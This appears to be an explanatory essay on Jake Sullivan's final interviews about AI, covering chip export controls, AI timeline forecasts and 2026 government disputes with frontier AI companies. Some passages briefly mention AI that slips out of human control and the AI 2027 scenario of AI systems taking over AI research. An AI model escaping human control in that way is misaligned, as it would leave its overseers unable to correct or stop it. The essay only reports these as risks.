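# Jake Sullivan's January 2025 exit interviews on artificial intelligence

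## Sullivan's role and the record of his last interviews

Jake Sullivan was President Joe Biden's national security adviser from January 2021 to January 2025. In his last five weeks in office, while handing over to Donald Trump's incoming team, he gave several interviews and public talks, some of which covered artificial intelligence (AI). He said AI would change national security within a few years, that the government needed a new relationship with the private companies building it, and that the United States had to stay ahead of China while also talking to it. The best known of these interviews is a phone call with the news site Axios, which published its account two days before he left office.

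### The job and his record on AI

A national security adviser is the president's chief White House aide on foreign and defence policy. He coordinates the departments that carry out that policy, such as State and Defense, but runs none of them. The National Security Council (NSC) staff works under him. Sullivan described the overwhelming majority of the staff as career officials from the departments and the intelligence agencies, according to the official White House transcript of his 13 January 2025 briefing. The adviser mostly controls which questions reach the president and how much time senior officials spend on each one.

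In *Jake Sullivan*, an interview with Jordan Schneider for the podcast ChinaTalk after he left office, Sullivan explained how he had directed that attention. He had two predecessors in mind as models: Brent Scowcroft, the honest broker who set out the arguments for the president, and Zbigniew Brzezinski, whose theory of geopolitics shaped decisions even during crises. Technology had a large place in Sullivan's own theory. He expected its intersection with national security to be "defining", so he set up a new NSC directorate for it "from whole cloth" and oversaw semiconductors, biotechnology and quantum computing himself. This is his own account, but the White House's chip policy in those years supports it.

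That policy concerned hardware. Companies train and run large AI models on specialised processors called advanced AI chips, most of which are designed by the American company Nvidia. The main buyers include frontier AI companies, the few firms (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) that build the most capable general-purpose models. Export controls are government rules that ban, or require a licence for, foreign sales of goods or technology with military uses. A government can try to keep chips from a rival's engineers, though it can hardly stop them from writing software.

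The Wire China, a business magazine, interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials to reconstruct how the Biden administration came to impose controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. Researchers from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, and from a commission on AI set up by Congress had argued for such controls. Several of them joined the administration by 2021 and, with Sullivan's backing, turned the idea into a plan, which Biden approved by early 2022. In August 2022 officials privately told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell two of its flagship chips, the A100 and the H100. On 16 September Sullivan said in a speech at a Washington think tank that staying a couple of generations ahead of China in such technologies was no longer enough and that "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible."

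The Commerce Department issued the controls on 7 October 2022. They covered high-performance chips and the machines that make them, and set a presumption of denial for China, meaning that officials would refuse export licences by default. They also used the foreign direct product rule, which extends American jurisdiction to goods made anywhere in the world with American technology. Without it, a factory in Taiwan could have sold China the same chips. Nvidia responded by designing modified versions for the Chinese market, the A800 and H800, which the department banned a year later.

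Several former officials told The Wire China that Tarun Chhabra, who worked under Sullivan at the NSC, was a key architect of the policy. Sullivan appears more as its sponsor and public voice. He supplied the slogan "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies, and took calls from company leaders once the rules were out. In January 2023 he hosted his Dutch and Japanese counterparts, whose countries make much of the world's chipmaking equipment, and both governments agreed by the end of that month to follow the American lead. Many of the officials spoke anonymously and were describing their own side's work, so the division of credit among them is less certain than the sequence of events. In The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026), Sullivan said that the first Trump administration had pioneered this kind of restriction when it moved to keep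 the most advanced Dutch chipmaking machines out of China, and that his team took the approach forward.

Two presidential documents make up the rest of the domestic record. The first, an executive order on AI that Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required developers of the most powerful models to report their training runs and safety tests to the government. It also covered civil rights, jobs and consumer protection, which are well outside a national security adviser's field. The order assigned Sullivan and the White House deputy chief of staff for policy to oversee a separate memorandum on AI and national security, which Biden signed on 24 October 2024. The memorandum directed the military and intelligence agencies to adopt frontier AI faster, limited how they could use it, and made protecting American AI from foreign spying a priority.

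Sullivan barely mentioned either document in his last weeks. The order came up at the 13 January briefing only because a reporter asked about AI systems that misidentify people of colour. He agreed that bias was a national security concern and said the order dealt with it. He brought up diplomacy more readily. At the same briefing he took credit for a first international set of standards on AI, which the UN General Assembly had adopted. A month earlier he had described a statement by Biden and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping that humans, not AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. He said that one sentence took "months, maybe years" to negotiate.

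### The appearances, in order

The list below includes the interviews in which AI did not come up, to show how much of what Sullivan chose to say was about AI.

- 17 December 2024, 92nd Street Y, New York. Sullivan talked on stage with Ian Bremmer, the political scientist who founded GZERO Media; GZERO Media's *an interview with outgoing US National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan* (2024) gives the date. The Middle East, China and Russia took up most of the evening, but near the end Sullivan spoke at some length about AI companies and about the clean energy that their computing would need.
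- 22 December 2024, CNN. In CNN's *Fareed Zakaria GPS* (2024) he discussed Iran, Syria, Ukraine and China. He did not name AI, though he did say that the United States should not sell China advanced technology that could be used against it.
- 10 January 2025, PBS NewsHour. AI does not come up in the transcript, which Schifrin, Sagalyn and Kopelev published as *Jake Sullivan on Biden's foreign policy legacy and Trump's unconventional tactics*. The nearest he came was a remark about protecting American technology from China and other adversaries.
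- 12 January 2025, CNN and a session with reporters. On the programme State of the Union, in the transcript from CNN (2025), he referred once to "the technology revolution" and did not name AI. The same day he answered reporters' questions about the AI diffusion rule, the administration's new limits on sales of advanced AI chips to most of the world, and spoke of a "critical time window" in the competition with China, according to Fox Business' *Biden White House announces 'final rule' on AI chip exports*.
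- 13 January 2025, White House briefing. A reporter asked him to name the greatest geopolitical threat to the United States, and he answered by talking about AI. He also defended the timing of the diffusion rule, which the White House announced that day.
- 13 January 2025, Bloomberg. He said that Trump was likely to keep the new chip limits, as Bloomberg Law's *Trump Likely to Maintain New AI Controls, Top Biden Aide Says* (2025) reported.
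- 14 January 2025, United States Institute of Peace, Washington. Sullivan shared the stage with his successor, Mike Waltz, and the former adviser Stephen Hadley put the questions. In the transcript, USIP's *Passing the Baton 2025* (2025), he called AI an "epochal challenge" that would transform national security during Waltz's time in the job.
- 14 January 2025, The Ezra Klein Show, a New York Times podcast. AI does come up, at least at the end: Jewish Insider's *Jake Sullivan* (2025) reports that he recommended Yuval Noah Harari's *Nexus*, a history of information networks that runs up to AI, and said that everyone should read it. The rest of that news report is about Israel, Gaza and American rivals, which is weak evidence that the rest of the podcast was too.
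- 18 January 2025, Axios. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, a regular column, presented a phone interview with Sullivan as a warning to the country and to the incoming administration. It is the only one of these pieces in which AI is the whole subject.

Sullivan probably cared a good deal about AI but had many other subjects to cover, and these appearances do not look like a campaign about it. When Fareed Zakaria asked what had surprised him most in the job, he chose the weakness of the defence industry. When Nick Schifrin of PBS asked what he wished he had had more time to accomplish, he could have raised AI but returned to alliances and adversaries. At the White House briefing, however, he brought up AI himself in answer to a question about threats, and according to Axios, he placed the call.

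### Transcripts and reported speech

The 92nd Street Y talk, the White House briefing and the Institute of Peace event deserve the most trust because each has a transcript that gives the questions and his answers at length. The White House, which is not a neutral publisher, released the first two transcripts, but Sullivan was speaking before a live audience at the first event and the press corps at the second. At the 92nd Street Y, Bremmer introduced him as a friend and did not press him hard on AI, which made the talk a weaker test of his views but does not make the transcript a less reliable record of what he said.

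Knowing the question matters most for the briefing. Asked for the greatest threat, Sullivan said that one could point to China or to Russia, and that he would answer "in a little bit of a different way". He then called the "scale, pace, and breathtaking speed" of AI's effect on the world the most consequential thing happening, and said that it would work either for the United States or against it. The Washington Examiner's *AI poses greatest geopolitical threat to US* (2025) presented this as an answer to the original question, and its headline restored the word "threat", which Sullivan had replaced with something that could go either way.

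The phrase "most consequential" is limited evidence of how Sullivan ranked AI, because he placed it somewhat differently a day later. When Hadley asked him at the Institute of Peace for the most pressing challenges, he started with the immediate crises, went on to China, and only then reached AI. He said that probably the most important thing for an adviser was to balance urgent business against long-term investment. Both answers are recorded verbatim.

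The Axios column needs to be read more carefully because it mixes short quotations from Sullivan with its writers' own prose, and almost all of its most dramatic language is outside the quotations. The word "catastrophic" is in quotation marks in the headline and the opening sentence, but it does not appear in any of the sentences quoted from him. He may well have used it, but a reader cannot tell what he was describing. The line that "the next few years will determine" whether AI leads to catastrophe, and whether China or America prevails, is not in quotation marks in the column. The phrase about "potentially God-like powers" ends with "he says", which makes it a paraphrase. The comparison that makes the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build the atomic bomb, seem tiny is not attributed to anyone. A later passage opens with "To distill Sullivan", which marks it as a summary. The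 passages on China include what unnamed members of "President Biden's high command" had told the writers in private, and nothing in the column shows that Sullivan was one of them.

Sullivan's quoted words are calmer than the headline, though not mild. He said failure could be "dramatic, and dramatically negative", naming the spread of lethal weapons, mass disruption of jobs and a flood of misinformation. He said there would have to be "a new model of relationship" with the companies. But he also said, "I personally am not an AI doomer", and that the country could seize the opportunities of AI if it managed the risks.

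The transcripts provide a check on some of Axios's paraphrases. Axios reports that Sullivan wanted Trump to try to work with Xi on a global framework for AI. This is credible, at least as a general aim, because Sullivan had said much the same at the 92nd Street Y, where he listed AI risks that could "spin out of control" among the matters on which American and Chinese interests ought to align (White House, 2024). There is less support for Axios's description of private firms "with the power of nation-states". When Bremmer put a similar idea to him in December, Sullivan agreed that the companies had a big effect on geopolitics but doubted that their leaders saw themselves as players alongside states. He could have changed his mind in a month, or Axios could have put his view more strongly than he did.

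The Bloomberg report is an even more limited record of his words because it paraphrases his forecast. It shows that he expected the chip limits to survive, but not how sure he was. After leaving office, he spoke at length to ChinaTalk, The Wire China and the podcast The Cognitive Revolution (*Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*). By then he knew what his successors had done, so any forecast he recalled in those interviews is weaker evidence than one he made in January 2025.

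## Why he thought the next few years would be decisive

Sullivan's answer about the "breathtaking speed" of AI at the White House briefing gave no timeframe, but he offered one the next day at the Institute of Peace. According to the USIP transcript, he said AI would transform societies, economies and national security "just in the time that Mike will sit in this seat". Sullivan presumably meant a presidential term, though Mike Waltz lost the job of national security adviser in May 2025, after little more than three months.

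The Axios column went further, saying in its writers' own words that the next few years would determine whether AI led to catastrophe. Sullivan himself listed the harms that failure could bring: "the democratization of extremely powerful and lethal weapons", meaning that far more people would have them, "massive disruption and dislocation of jobs", and "an avalanche of misinformation". In the same call he said that he was not an "AI doomer", slang for someone who expects AI to wipe out or overpower humanity. The two statements are compatible because his list concerns what people would do with AI and how it would affect their work, not machines escaping human control.

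### From speed to urgency

Sullivan did not fully explain his reasoning during those last weeks. He had come closest on 24 October 2024, in a speech at the National War College that launched the national security memorandum on AI. The White House published the speech as *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (2024).

He began with how fast AI was advancing. Until 2018, he said, scientists had worked out the structures of about 150,000 proteins, sometimes after years of laboratory work on a single one. By 2022 Google DeepMind had released predicted structures for hundreds of millions. He asked the officers to imagine the same rate of change in rocketry or stealth, and said that an AI application they were working on could look fundamentally different in six weeks. Protein structure is a somewhat favorable example, because DeepMind's system could learn from the 150,000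 known structures, and few problems in war or diplomacy have so many correct answers to learn from. His broader claim that progress routinely beats projections appears only in Axios's paraphrase, though it fits the speech.

His other premise was that government is slow. At the 92nd Street Y, Ian Bremmer said that technology was moving a lot faster than national security government (*Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan in a Conversation with Ian Bremmer*, 2024). Sullivan himself had warned in October that the country could have the best AI models and still lose to a rival that put them to use sooner. He was blunter after leaving office, when he called the government's record of adopting new technology "historically slow" on The Cognitive Revolution. He also said there that Congress tends to act only after real damage, whether from one catastrophe or from a run of smaller shocks such as job losses.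 He admitted that he had used AI tools much less as national security adviser, when he worked on AI every day, than he did afterwards.

If AI improves within months and government takes years to respond, a new administration has to start early to have anything ready by the end of its term. This argument applies well to anything that takes a long time to build, such as large amounts of generating capacity. Sullivan said in October that the United States would risk falling behind unless it added tens or even hundreds of gigawatts of clean power "in the next few years".

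Sullivan's argument for acting early is stronger for preparation than for rules. If an application can change beyond recognition in six weeks, a rule written for it today may be out of date before anyone enforces it. Sullivan more or less accepted this in the podcast interview, saying that so much uncertainty made it hard to dictate terms, and that government should develop standards and tools now and choose later when to use them.

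### How much of the claim is his

Most accounts of what Sullivan said conflate the claims that AI will change a great deal soon, that it could cause a catastrophe, and that the next few years will determine the outcome. A person could easily believe one of these and doubt the others.

Sullivan plainly believed that AI would soon change a great deal, and in January he said so with little hedging. He had been more careful in October, when he told his audience that some experts expected capabilities to keep growing exponentially, with dramatic results "well within this decade", while others thought progress had reached a plateau or soon would. He called the uncertainty "unprecedented" and said that the government had to be ready for the whole range. He may have hedged less in January because he was speaking at a podium and on a shared stage, where he had little opportunity to qualify his answers.

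Whether or not Sullivan chose the word "catastrophe", his phrase "dramatic, and dramatically negative" and his remark about lethal weapons come close to it in meaning. But he was describing what might happen if the United States got AI wrong, and he did not say how likely that was.

The claim that the next few years will decide the outcome has the weakest support. Sullivan's own words came closest to it in his October remark about electricity and in the phrase "critical time window" that Fox Business quoted, and both concerned America's lead over its rivals. He later said he expected no end state in the competition with China in which one side simply wins, which is hard to reconcile with Axios's line that the next few years would settle who prevails.

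### What he thought about timing

The podcast interview best shows how sure Sullivan was. 80,000 Hours' *Inside the Biden admin's AI Policy approach*, which republished it, dates it to August 2025. When the host, Nathan Labenz, asked how soon he expected very powerful AI, Sullivan said its arrival within a couple of years was a "distinct possibility" and that policy should assume as much. Asked in effect whether it was certain by 2027, 2028 or even 2030, he said no, because very smart people disagreed.

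He had looked into the fast end of that range. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, describes AI systems taking over AI research and improving very rapidly from there. Sullivan said he had read it, shared it widely and phoned people to ask how right it was. Some technologists told him it was entirely credible, and others that it was less so.

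In the same interview he sorted the effects of AI into four categories, each with risks and opportunities:

- Security: cyberattacks and biological weapons in the hands of small groups, and "wonder weapons" in the hands of a rival state.
- Economics: job losses, and wealth and power concentrated among a few.
- Society: misinformation and alienation.
- Existential questions: AI that slips out of human control, or superintelligence that transforms everything for good or ill.

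Of the three harms he had listed to Axios, one concerned security, one economics and one society. He said that he took existential questions seriously but found them "too imponderable at the moment", and that solving nearer problems would build the "muscles" for the larger ones. Labenz reasonably replied that this seemed to depend on having enough time, and Sullivan did not fully answer him. He said that concrete work on known risks was the best preparation even if things were heading towards the *AI 2027* scenario. That may be true of some risks, since better defences against cyberattacks would help in almost any future. But his own warning about the pace of AI is a reason to worry about leaving existential questions until last.

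### The case that AI will spread slowly

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case against this sense of urgency in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They do not deny that AI models are improving quickly, but they argue that companies still have to turn better models into useful products, and that people and institutions then have to change how they work, which takes decades. Electricity is their main precedent. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they redesigned their buildings, production lines and jobs around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as they are in much of national security. If they are right, no single presidential term is likely to be decisive, and drastic early measures could do more harm than good.

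In his October speech, Sullivan described experts who thought that the "last-mile work" of applying existing capabilities would matter most for the foreseeable future. His own complaints about the Pentagon support this view, because a military that struggles to adopt AI will not be transformed by it quickly. He replied that rivals might adopt it faster.

Better test scores cannot decide between the two views, since both allow for them. More useful evidence would show whether AI's abilities carry over from tests into ordinary work, and how soon they affect jobs, output and attacks. If capabilities rose sharply for several years while jobs, output and attacks barely changed, that would favour Narayanan and Kapoor's view. A sharp change in these measures within a few years would favour Sullivan's.

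### How the forecast looked by late 2026

Events have confirmed his view on capabilities. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon," the length of task it completes half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled human would need. The tasks are largely software work. METR's original chart showed the horizon doubling about every four months. In November 2026 METR added much longer tasks and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's own account of the update, adds that those capabilities are getting harder to measure. An earlier post, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, estimated that the horizon was growing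 about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027.

The trend is more certain than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as their length increases from 2 to 30 minutes, but get steadily harder beyond that. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks.

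It is much less clear how far these gains carry over to work without checkable answers. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reported. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports a clear acceleration since 2024, when companies began releasing models that reason through a problem before answering, but warns that it may not extend to tasks whose results are hard to verify.

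Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, provides the most direct evidence for the slow view. Naam compared data OpenAI and Google have published on how their own staff use AI with what benchmark trends would predict for the same models. At a stricter standard of 80% success, the predicted horizon was 33 times what OpenAI saw in-house and 41 times what Google saw. Naam's figures put the in-house horizons at only around ten minutes. The predictions are converted from a different index, and Anthropic, which may be ahead of both companies, has not released comparable data. These limitations probably don't account for such a large gap, which Naam found was growing.

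The strongest evidence on the other side also comes from Anthropic. METR estimated in November 2026 that AI progress there was running at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, some of whom wrote *AI 2027*, calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of that scenario. They now all think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Their update relies heavily on one estimate for one company, from a report that METR had to publish with heavy redactions. Still, it makes Sullivan's refusal to rule out 2027 look sensible.

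### Testing the three harms

Sullivan gave no number or date for any of the harms he listed to Axios, so those warnings are harder to test than his forecast about capabilities. On lethal weapons, he was already treating AI-assisted hacking as an immediate risk in August 2025. But breaking into a computer falls well short of killing people, and no small group is publicly known to have used AI to build a weapon and cause mass deaths.

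He made a milder claim about jobs to The Cognitive Revolution than the "massive disruption" he listed for Axios. He said that whatever the balance of jobs gained and lost, many people would be disrupted and would need better social insurance than the country offers. That could happen while total employment held steady, so a low unemployment rate would not prove him wrong. Counting layoffs blamed on AI would not show whether he was right either, because companies can blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and the count would miss companies that quietly stop hiring.

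Misinformation is even harder to judge, because the amount of AI-made material in circulation doesn't measure how many people it misled, and much of that material may be harmless. In August 2025 Sullivan paired this risk with alienation, which is also hard to measure, and contrasted both with the prospect of giving everyone access to teachers, doctors and personalised medical care.

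## What he said about government and the private AI companies

The government Sullivan served made few of the decisions that would prevent the harms he feared from AI. An Axios column reported that he contrasted AI with atomic weapons, space and the internet because AI was being developed outside government and its system of security clearances. That is the column's paraphrase, but the show notes to The Cognitive Revolution quote him making much the same point in August 2025, when he called AI the first technology with such profound uses in national security "that the government really had very little to do with".

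The government paid for the atomic bomb and the Moon landings, set the goals and decided who could see the results, though private contractors did much of the work. For nuclear research, Congress put secrecy into law with the Atomic Energy Act. A frontier AI company chooses for itself what to train, when to release it and on what terms to sell it, and officials may not know what a new model can do until the company tells them.

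### The "new model of relationship"

Sullivan told Axios that the relationship between government and the private AI companies would have to change because of "the sheer capability in the hands of a private actor". He said the new arrangement might be "guardrails and regulation" with some government support, or "something more ambitious than that". Some of the smartest people he knew, he said, were still working on the question. He did not specify the more ambitious option, which could mean anything from joint research projects to public ownership. Calling it a "partnership" goes slightly beyond his quoted words, because the lines about joining forces with the companies are the columnists' own.

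His colleague Ben Buchanan, Biden's adviser on AI, later defended this kind of vagueness. In an interview excerpted in *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, Ezra Klein pointed out that officials expected a historic change within two or three years, yet had kept nearly everything voluntary and asked companies only to share safety data. Buchanan replied that officials could see the technology coming without having a "14-point plan" for 2027 or 2028. That is reasonable up to a point, but it meant the administration left its successor a description of the problem with very few proposals for dealing with it.

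Sullivan had said more about the companies themselves at the 92nd Street Y in December. According to the White House transcript, he named Google, Microsoft and Meta and called the lead they had given the country "a national asset", but he also called them "independent actors" with their own incentives and strategies, unlike Chinese state-owned enterprises. He thought their aims mostly matched those of the United States, and that their influence on world politics was a by-product rather than a goal. But a company that does not see itself as a geopolitical player has no particular reason to consider the geopolitical effects of releasing a model.

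He added that America's technological edge had always depended on start-ups as well as big companies, and that "the little guys" had to be able to come forward. This may have been partly a reply to a prominent investor who had accused the administration, days earlier, of planning the opposite.

### Andreessen's accusation

The investor was Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who was advising Trump's transition team. He made the accusation to Bari Weiss in a December 2024 interview, The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*. TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024) summarised the passage on AI. Andreessen had met officials in May 2024, found the meetings "absolutely horrifying" and came away believing that they wanted the government to control AI. The meetings played a key part in his decision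 to endorse Trump.

As Andreessen described it, officials would let a few large companies build advanced AI under close supervision and would protect them from competition in return. A few companies are easier to supervise than hundreds. Few investors would back a start-up that the government did not intend to let compete. Andreessen also worried about censorship, telling Weiss that censorship of AI would be "a million times more dangerous" than censorship of social media. A government that supervises a few companies dependent on its protection is well placed to influence their models' output.

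Andreessen had a financial interest in the argument. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) had already called bad government policy the greatest threat to start-ups, which their firm funds. The Free Press also disclosed that he and his wife were small early investors in the publication.

Sullivan told Axios that his own conversation with Andreessen had a very different tone. He said Andreessen told him that a national security adviser should consider not only the dangers of AI but also why it was better for the world's AI applications to run on "American rails" than on another country's. Sullivan called this "a very fair point". It fits Andreessen's warning in July 2023, reported by Fortune (2023), that China would sell AI surveillance systems to foreign leaders on top of the 5G networks it had already supplied. Nvidia used a similar argument against the chip limits.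 Sullivan did not concede anything about start-ups or government control, because in his telling Andreessen had not raised them.

### What is known about the meetings

Both sides agree that Sullivan and Andreessen met. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz discussed their dealings with Washington in a podcast, *Trump Vs. Biden*, published on 16 July 2024. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* quotes them saying they had met Sullivan, the White House chief of staff Jeff Zients and the commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. But Andreessen's complaint was about young, "radicalized" staff, and nothing shows that Sullivan was present when Andreessen met them, so the two men may have been describing different meetings.

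Horowitz gave a milder version in that podcast than Andreessen did in December. He complained that people in the White House thought they knew that start-ups would not matter and that only a few companies would be able to field big models. That is a forecast, and an unsurprising one given what such models cost to train. Andreessen instead described a plan to keep AI in the hands of a few companies. He may have mistaken the forecast for a plan, or he may have heard something worse that Horowitz left out.

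Other people's testimony does not settle it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had also met with the administration, said of the accusation, "I don't think it's true," in Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*. He added that nobody had proposed such an arrangement in the meetings he attended. Loyalty is unlikely to explain his denial, since he also called the administration ineffective, but OpenAI would have been one of the protected companies. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, wrote "True" in response to Andreessen's account in March 2026, as MRC Free Speech America (2026) reported. Sacks pointed out that Biden's AI staff had gone to work for Anthropic, but their later jobs are poor evidence of what they said in 2024.

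The administration's actions are easier to check. The administration required reports on training runs and safety tests, which is far less than deciding who may build AI. Andreessen could fairly answer that he feared what it would do in a second term, which nobody can test. An official may well have raised the idea in May 2024, but there is little evidence that it was policy.

### Who decides, and under what law

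Despite their quarrel, Sullivan and Andreessen both wanted American AI to lead and start-ups to compete. The difference between "guardrails" and the control Andreessen feared depends on who decides how a powerful model is released and used, and what law binds that person. If the government may delay a dangerous model only under published criteria, by a deadline and subject to appeal in court, companies can plan around the power and officials can't easily abuse it. If the same power is exercised through private conversations, a company whose revenue depends on approval has to give officials more or less what they ask. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warned of this in May 2026, when the White House was considering a review of models before release.

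### The June 2026 order and the Anthropic withdrawal

Trump signed the order, Executive Order 14409, the following month. It created a clearing house for the government and companies to share information about software flaws, and a "voluntary framework" for giving officials early access to the most advanced models. The review could last up to 30 days before release, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing*. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement. A legal analysis in Just Security argued that it could hardly have imposed one, because a president needs a statute to require licences and the order cited none.

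The Commerce Department soon took another route, using export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (Conner, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. A public AI service has no easy way to check its users' nationality, which is presumably why the ban led to a withdrawal for everyone. Sullivan's team had used export controls to keep chips from China, whereas the department now applied them to a finished American product that Americans were already using.

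The way the ban ended did little to clarify the rules. Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump says he no longer views Anthropic as a national security threat* that Trump met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at the G7 summit and afterwards said that the company had "behaved very responsibly" and that he no longer saw it as a threat. The models returned on 1 July. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases but objected to this way of doing it.

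On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations that the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported that OpenAI said such a process should not become "the long-term default". Altman later said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks but did not say what they were (Smillie, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*, 2026). By September he was calling the review of OpenAI's next model, Astra, a "productive process" (Axios, *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026). He may have meant it, but he also had reason to be polite because OpenAI had a model awaiting release.

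Some of the sharpest critics had worked on AI policy for Trump or Biden. Dean Ball, formerly of Trump's White House, wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the voluntary programme was really an involuntary licensing regime, and that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to pass. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, called the approvals "vibes-based" and said that officials who dismissed the risks had never hired the experts needed to judge them. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) found some in the industry longing for Biden-style regulation. Companies still had some freedom to refuse, and Techdirt mentions reports that Meta would not let the government vet its models in advance.

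The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August and kept it secret, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Protect Democracy, a legal advocacy group, is suing to obtain it (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). In October, Conner was still asking which models it covered and who was allowed to read it. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, which is supposed to be independent, had been asked to report informally to a White House office, an arrangement that brings technical judgement closer to the politicians.

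### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

The other dispute was over how the government could use a model it was paying for. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Amodei until the end of the week to allow unrestricted military use of Anthropic's models, according to Brookings' *Does the Anthropic-Pentagon feud mean the end of responsible AI*. Anthropic wanted guarantees that the military would not use them for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. It refused, and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, which restricts military contractors from doing business with it. The New York Times' *Why the Pentagon Wants to Destroy Anthropic* (2026) notes that the government had never applied that label to an American company.

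Amodei did not oppose military AI. He told CBS News that Anthropic had been the most proactive AI company in working with the government, and in remarks broadcast by WBUR (2026), he spoke of defending the country against China and Russia. Anthropic is close to what Sullivan meant by an independent actor, a company that shares most of the government's aims but refuses some of its requests.

A customer may reject a supplier's terms, and the Pentagon had an alternative within hours, when OpenAI agreed to supply its classified networks. OpenAI said its contract achieved the same restrictions by different means (Fortune, 2026). If so, the Pentagon can't have been objecting only to the restrictions themselves. The designation also went well beyond taking the Pentagon's business elsewhere, because it put pressure on Anthropic's other customers.

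The courts have split over it. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation, two to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

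The majority's reasoning could apply to almost any frontier developer, not just Anthropic, because any company that maintains and updates its own models can influence them. Sullivan had said that the government must take the companies' independence into account, but under this reasoning their independence can be grounds for excluding them.

### Partnership or control

Sullivan told The Cognitive Revolution that decisions about when to use new rules should come from "careful dialogue between Washington and Silicon Valley and the rest of the country". In OpenAI's reviews, the company and the government talked and the model changed, but the rest of the country cannot take part because the rules of the process are secret. Sullivan had also recommended building up the tools and standards in advance, which officials had not done.

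Andreessen was right to fear that a White House might use informal power over AI companies, though the candidate he backed was the one who did so. His other prediction, that the government would protect a few companies, fits much less well. Anthropic, one of the largest developers, suffered most. Start-ups were mainly affected as customers, when the government chose who could use GPT-5.6 first. Neither Sullivan's partnership nor Andreessen's cartel emerged, though the government's power over model releases came closer to the control Andreessen described.

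In September, experts and former government evaluators said that Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be trying to set their own safety rules in an unregulated market, according to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). A statute could prevent that and also limit officials' discretion. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, argued that the June order had the right structure but should have been mandatory. Congress would have to make it mandatory, and Duffy, in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, described Congress as largely absent from the Anthropic dispute.

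## China, chip controls and what he left to the Trump administration

Sullivan wanted the United States to beat China at building AI and to agree with China on limits to it. According to the White House transcript of the 13 January 2025 briefing, he said the country had to stay ahead and "shape the rules of the road", and that the stakes would be "just profound" if China determined the future of AI. Five days later, Axios reported that he thought Trump should seek a global framework with Xi Jinping, much as the world had done with nuclear weapons.

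### Managed competition

Chinese officials saw a contradiction in this. Sullivan told Ian Bremmer in December 2024 that early in his tenure they had asked why they should cooperate with a country intent on competing with them. It's a fair question, because a government that thinks it is in a race will suspect that any limit its rival proposes is a trick to slow it down, and American officials had openly said they wanted as large a lead as possible.

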